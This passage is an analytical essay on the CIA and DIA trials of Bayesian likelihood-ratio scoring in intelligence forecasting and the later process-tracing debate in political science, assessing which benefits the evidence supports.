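The starting odds also had a large effect. If the replay had started at 1 to 30, the same evidence would have brought the odds only to 1 to 3 in October. Zlotnick had hoped that a long list of evidence would make the starting odds unimportant. But the huge number of reports from Cuba covered only a few subjects, and he had to combine reports about the same event to avoid counting it more than once. He suggested that analysts in this position report how far the odds have shifted since the start, and repeat the calculation with several sets of ratios.

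His later article describes other difficulties that the tests brought to light:

- **Evidence ages.** In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders gave assurances that their aid to Cuba was defensive. Even if this was true when they said it, they could change their plans a month later.
- **Some evidence is a cause.** President Kennedy publicly warned against sending missiles. He was more likely to do so if missiles were on their way, which would favour the missile hypothesis, but he meant the warnings to deter the shipment. Zlotnick advises analysts to imagine even odds before such a warning and ask what the odds should be after it. The answer is the likelihood ratio.
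- **A broad hypothesis can adapt.** Once a large country has threatened a small one for weeks, "no invasion" comes to mean "extreme pressure that stops just short of invasion". Troops moving to the border then fit both hypotheses almost equally well, and have a ratio near 1.
- **Doubts about a conclusion spread to its sources.** An analyst who thinks the Soviet Union would never be so foolish as to send missiles will also doubt the refugees who report seeing them.

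Zlotnick points out that analysts face all of these difficulties whether or not they use numbers.

### Six analysts and a war that never came

Hindsight can influence a replay of past events, so the CIA also tried the method on a live question. In August 1969, several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month. Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes how six senior analysts from six CIA offices tracked two hypotheses through September: that the attack would come that month, and that it would not.

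On 30 August the analysts' probabilities for an attack were 20%, 20%, 25%, 35%, 40% and 85%. Each week they gave a new intuitive probability and listed the events that had influenced them. The organisers merged the lists and removed duplicates. For every event on the merged list, each analyst judged how probable it was that the event had really happened, and how probable the event would be if an attack was coming and if one was not. A version of Bayes' rule turned these judgements into a second, calculated probability.

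One possible item of evidence was that the Soviet Union had not called up any reserves, which would be less probable if it was about to attack. Fisk does not give any analyst's likelihoods for this item.

For five of the six analysts, the calculated probability of a Soviet attack stayed below the intuitive one all month. The Soviet Union did not attack, so an official would have done better to rely on the calculations. Analyst B's calculated probabilities, however, were always higher than the intuitive ones.

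This is very weak evidence that the method improves forecasts. If the calculations were as likely to raise an analyst's estimates as to lower them, they would still lower at least five out of six about 11% of the time. The analysts also scored the same list of events about the same war, so they did not provide six independent tests. Halving every intuitive estimate would also have beaten intuition for all six. The experiment needed to include some wars that did happen, so that good use of evidence could be distinguished from a habit of giving low numbers.

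Fisk would not say that the method was better at forecasting, and valued it more as an "accounting system". Before the experiment, analysts accused each other of ignoring important facts, and nobody could check because there was no record of what each had considered. Afterwards, anyone could see that Analyst B had given no weight to Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin's visit to Peking, while Analyst E had treated it as a strong sign that there would be no war.

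Analyst E praised the experiment for making participants identify what had influenced them and expose it to criticism. Analyst C mainly valued exchanging ideas and information at the meetings, which might have helped even if participants hadn't written down likelihoods.

### Two years of watching the Middle East

The CIA's Office of Political Research later turned the method into a regular product. Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, describes its reports on the Middle East from autumn 1974 to June 1976. A group of analysts, whose size he does not give, assessed four hypotheses about the next 30 days:

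- Syria, Israel and Egypt plan no major hostilities.
- Syria plans a major attack on Israel, alone or with other Arab states.
- Israel plans to attack one or more Arab states.
- Egypt plans to disavow its disengagement agreement.

In Schweitzer's simplified example, an analyst puts the probability of an Israeli attack on Syria at 10%. Israel's finance minister then says that the economic situation is one of war and scarcity. The analyst gives this statement a likelihood of 0.99 if Israel is planning an attack and 0.80 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 1.24, or 0.9 decibans, which raises the probability of an attack to 12%.

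Both likelihoods are far too high for one particular remark, but only their ratio matters. Small ratios also compound, which is a bigger problem. If ministers made 20 gloomy remarks in the same period and the analyst scored each one this way, the probability of an attack would rise from 10% to 89%. Schweitzer told participants to score only one item from any group they saw as overlapping, so the result depended heavily on how well they noticed overlaps.

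None of the hostilities happened during the project, and the evidence had not suggested they would. Schweitzer reports that the calculations moved towards "no hostilities" earlier than the analysts' intuition did. He accepts that this is weak evidence that the calculations would have warned of a war, and the same is true of Fisk's result.

Running the project for two years revealed some practical problems. Reports reached readers at least three days after the evidence, too late for a crisis. The 30-day window kept moving, so analysts had to discard old evidence and start again from new intuitive priors. Some people found it easy to think in probabilities, but a few needed constant retraining. News reports covered events and left out periods when little happened, so the coordinator sometimes added an item for analysts to judge how likely it was that *only* these events would occur under each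 hypothesis.

Some analysts also occasionally seemed to manipulate the results. When they disliked the trend in their calculated probabilities, they chose likelihoods that would change it. Schweitzer almost eliminated this by making the calculated results anonymous and publishing the analysts' hunches, with their names, on a separate chart.

The reports were popular, but he suspected that this might have more to do with their brief format and clear graphs than with the quality of the estimates.

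### Why the practice faded

In June 1975, the CIA published a handbook on Bayesian analysis. In January 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) began a simpler experiment, in which it put percentages next to the judgements in some of its reports. Its director, Samuel Wilson, wanted to know why his analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters did.

*If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes how the DIA surveyed 750 readers of one series of reports. Only 128 replied, but most of them liked the percentages, and in July 1976 the agency adopted percentages for all major judgements in that series. The practice lasted at least until August 1977 and probably a couple of years more.

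Marchio thinks one of the main reasons the experiments with numbers ended was that their most powerful supporters left. Other readers had never shown much interest. In interviews published in 1977, none of 97 producers and users of intelligence mentioned the experiments as an example to follow. Some analysts also worried that percentages would make a hunch look more precise than it was. One analyst who had used percentages thought that training was sometimes inadequate and that the agency had not consistently tracked whether its judgements were right.

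These reasons concern the DIA's percentages, and Marchio does not explain why the CIA stopped working with likelihood ratios. The same problems probably affected that work even more, because an analyst has to supply several likelihoods for every item of evidence instead of one percentage for a conclusion. One CIA employee took a course that included Bayesian analysis and found no support for using any of it at work.

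The lack of tracking was probably the most damaging problem, because an office that never checks its forecasts can't show a sceptical new director that the extra work is worthwhile.

### Are the numbers invented?

Most objections to the method date from the time of the trials. Blunt, Luckie and colleagues (1967), in *The Role of Plausible Reasoning Within Military Intelligence*, a report for the US Navy, identified three obstacles: setting up the hypotheses, finding the numbers, and dealing with pieces of evidence that depend on each other.

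Zlotnick answered the complaint about numbers by pointing out that people have always put numbers on their beliefs when they bet. Analysts will disagree about the right ratio, but they also disagree when they use words, and words make the disagreement harder to see.

Political scientists have recently had the same argument about process tracing, their name for weighing rival explanations of a single event. Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, criticised the Bayesian version for lacking clear instructions and for not warning researchers about what could go wrong. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield replied in 2021, and an imaginary murder became the test case. Adam may have acted alone, Bertrand may have acted alone, or Bertrand may have lured the victim to a place where Adam was waiting. The critic gave each story a prior of one third and scored three clues:

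| Clue | Adam alone | Bertrand alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A witness saw Adam's car near the scene | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| Receipts put Bertrand at a distant restaurant | 0.14 | 0.005 | 0.14 |
| Bertrand left a voicemail asking the victim to deliver papers near the scene | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| **Probability after all three clues** | 8% | 0.1% | 92% |

The critic found the result alarming. The calculation made a conspiracy 92% probable, although no evidence connected the two suspects with each other.

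The alarm is justified, but the table makes the cause easy to find. The car and the receipts do not distinguish a conspiracy from Adam acting alone, so only the voicemail, with a ratio of 12, separates the two. A prior of one third is also very generous for an elaborate plot. If the plot's prior is 5% and the other two stories split the rest equally, the same clues make the plot 56% probable. If Bertrand often sent the victim on this errand, the voicemail might have a likelihood of 0.3 under each of the other two stories, and the probability of a plot would then fall to 17%. It would have been harder to correct someone who had only written that the clues "strongly suggest" a conspiracy.

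Fairfield and Charman admit that assigning the numbers involves "a substantial dose of arbitrariness", which can limit the method's usefulness when the evidence is complex. They claim its main benefits are showing exactly where scholars disagree and training intuition. The murder is better evidence that the method shows where scholars disagree than that its final percentage can be trusted.

### What if both explanations are true?

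Zaks also objected that many hypotheses in political science take the form "this matters, too", so they don't rule out rival hypotheses. Bayes' rule still holds when hypotheses overlap, but their probabilities can add up to more than 1, and evidence for one may not count against another.

Bennett and colleagues answer that researchers can nearly always fix this with more careful wording. They take two possible causes of mass protest against a dictatorship: religious or nationalist leaders who are independent of the regime, and a stolen election. These can produce at least five exclusive hypotheses:

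1. Independent leaders are the central cause.
2. Stolen elections are the central cause.
3. Protest is unlikely without both.
4. Leaders are essential, and a stolen election makes protest more likely and larger.
5. Each contributes independently.

Five hypotheses form ten pairs, but a researcher needs only four likelihood ratios, each comparing one hypothesis with the same reference hypothesis. Dividing one of these ratios by another gives the ratio for each of the remaining six pairs.

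Bennett and colleagues also show why it is risky to invent special rules for overlapping hypotheses. Zaks had earlier proposed calculating the probability of a clue when two theories are both true by multiplying the probabilities of *not* seeing the clue under each theory, then subtracting the result from 1. Suppose a clue has a probability of 50% under a narrow theory and 60% under a broader theory that includes it. The rule gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 80%. But if the broader theory is true, the narrow one must be too, so the probability of the clue when both are true should be 60%.

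They are right about the logic, but making hypotheses exclusive can add a lot of work. Schweitzer admitted that his four hypotheses might overlap. An Israeli attack, for example, could lead Egypt to disavow its agreement. Syria, Israel and Egypt could each act or not act, which gives eight exclusive combinations, so each analyst would need to estimate eight likelihoods instead of four for every item of news.

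### Is it worth the work?

The effort of scoring is hardest to justify when the answer was already clear. Fairfield and Charman's long scoring of the Chilean tax reform supported the explanation Fairfield had already published. The Cuban replay for mid-September agreed with the official estimate. In both cases, the people who chose the numbers already knew the earlier conclusion, so the agreement adds little support for it.

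A group could use the method selectively, describing most of its evidence in words and scoring only the items that its members interpret differently, such as Kosygin's visit in Fisk's experiment. The group would not get an overall probability, but that was the least reliable part of the method in these trials. Zlotnick thought that even a list of evidence without numbers would be useful, because a very short list would show readers how much an estimate depended on prior opinion.

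### Which benefits does the evidence support?

The best-supported benefit of scoring is that it shows where analysts disagree. Fisk and Schweitzer both found that analysts could use scores to trace a dispute to particular items, and the murder case shows the same thing on a small scale. Most of this evidence comes from people who ran or joined the projects and liked them, but the benefit is easy to check, since the record shows whether B and E read Kosygin's visit differently. Locating a disagreement doesn't always resolve it, though. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, people learned a lot about why they disagreed about AI but barely changed their forecasts.

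There is some evidence that thinking about diagnostic value helps people choose what to watch. The institute found that questions from its search were more informative than popular ones, by the forecasters' own estimates. The CIA trials did not test this, because the analysts scored whatever news arrived.

The claim that likelihood ratios improve forecasts has the weakest support. Fisk mentions dozens of experiments, in most of which the Bayesian method did better, but he gives no effect sizes, and the researchers he credits worked largely with simulated problems. Bayes' theorem can't settle the matter either, because it guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the likelihoods, and analysts may supply poor ones.

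The CIA trials had no comparison group that spent the same time discussing the same evidence without giving likelihoods, so nobody can tell whether the ratios or the meetings helped. The trials also included too few surprises for a good test. Zlotnick explained that surprises are hard to get in intelligence work because next week usually looks like this week, so a researcher might have to follow many quiet crises to observe a single sudden attack.

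AI forecasters would not have to wait as long. Researchers could randomly assign several hundred people to two groups and give both the same questions about benchmark scores, company revenue and incidents over the next year. Each month, one group would update its probabilities directly, and the other would judge likelihoods and let a computer calculate the updated probabilities. The events of 2025 and 2026 suggest that a year would bring plenty of surprises, and that nothing would happen on many of the questions.
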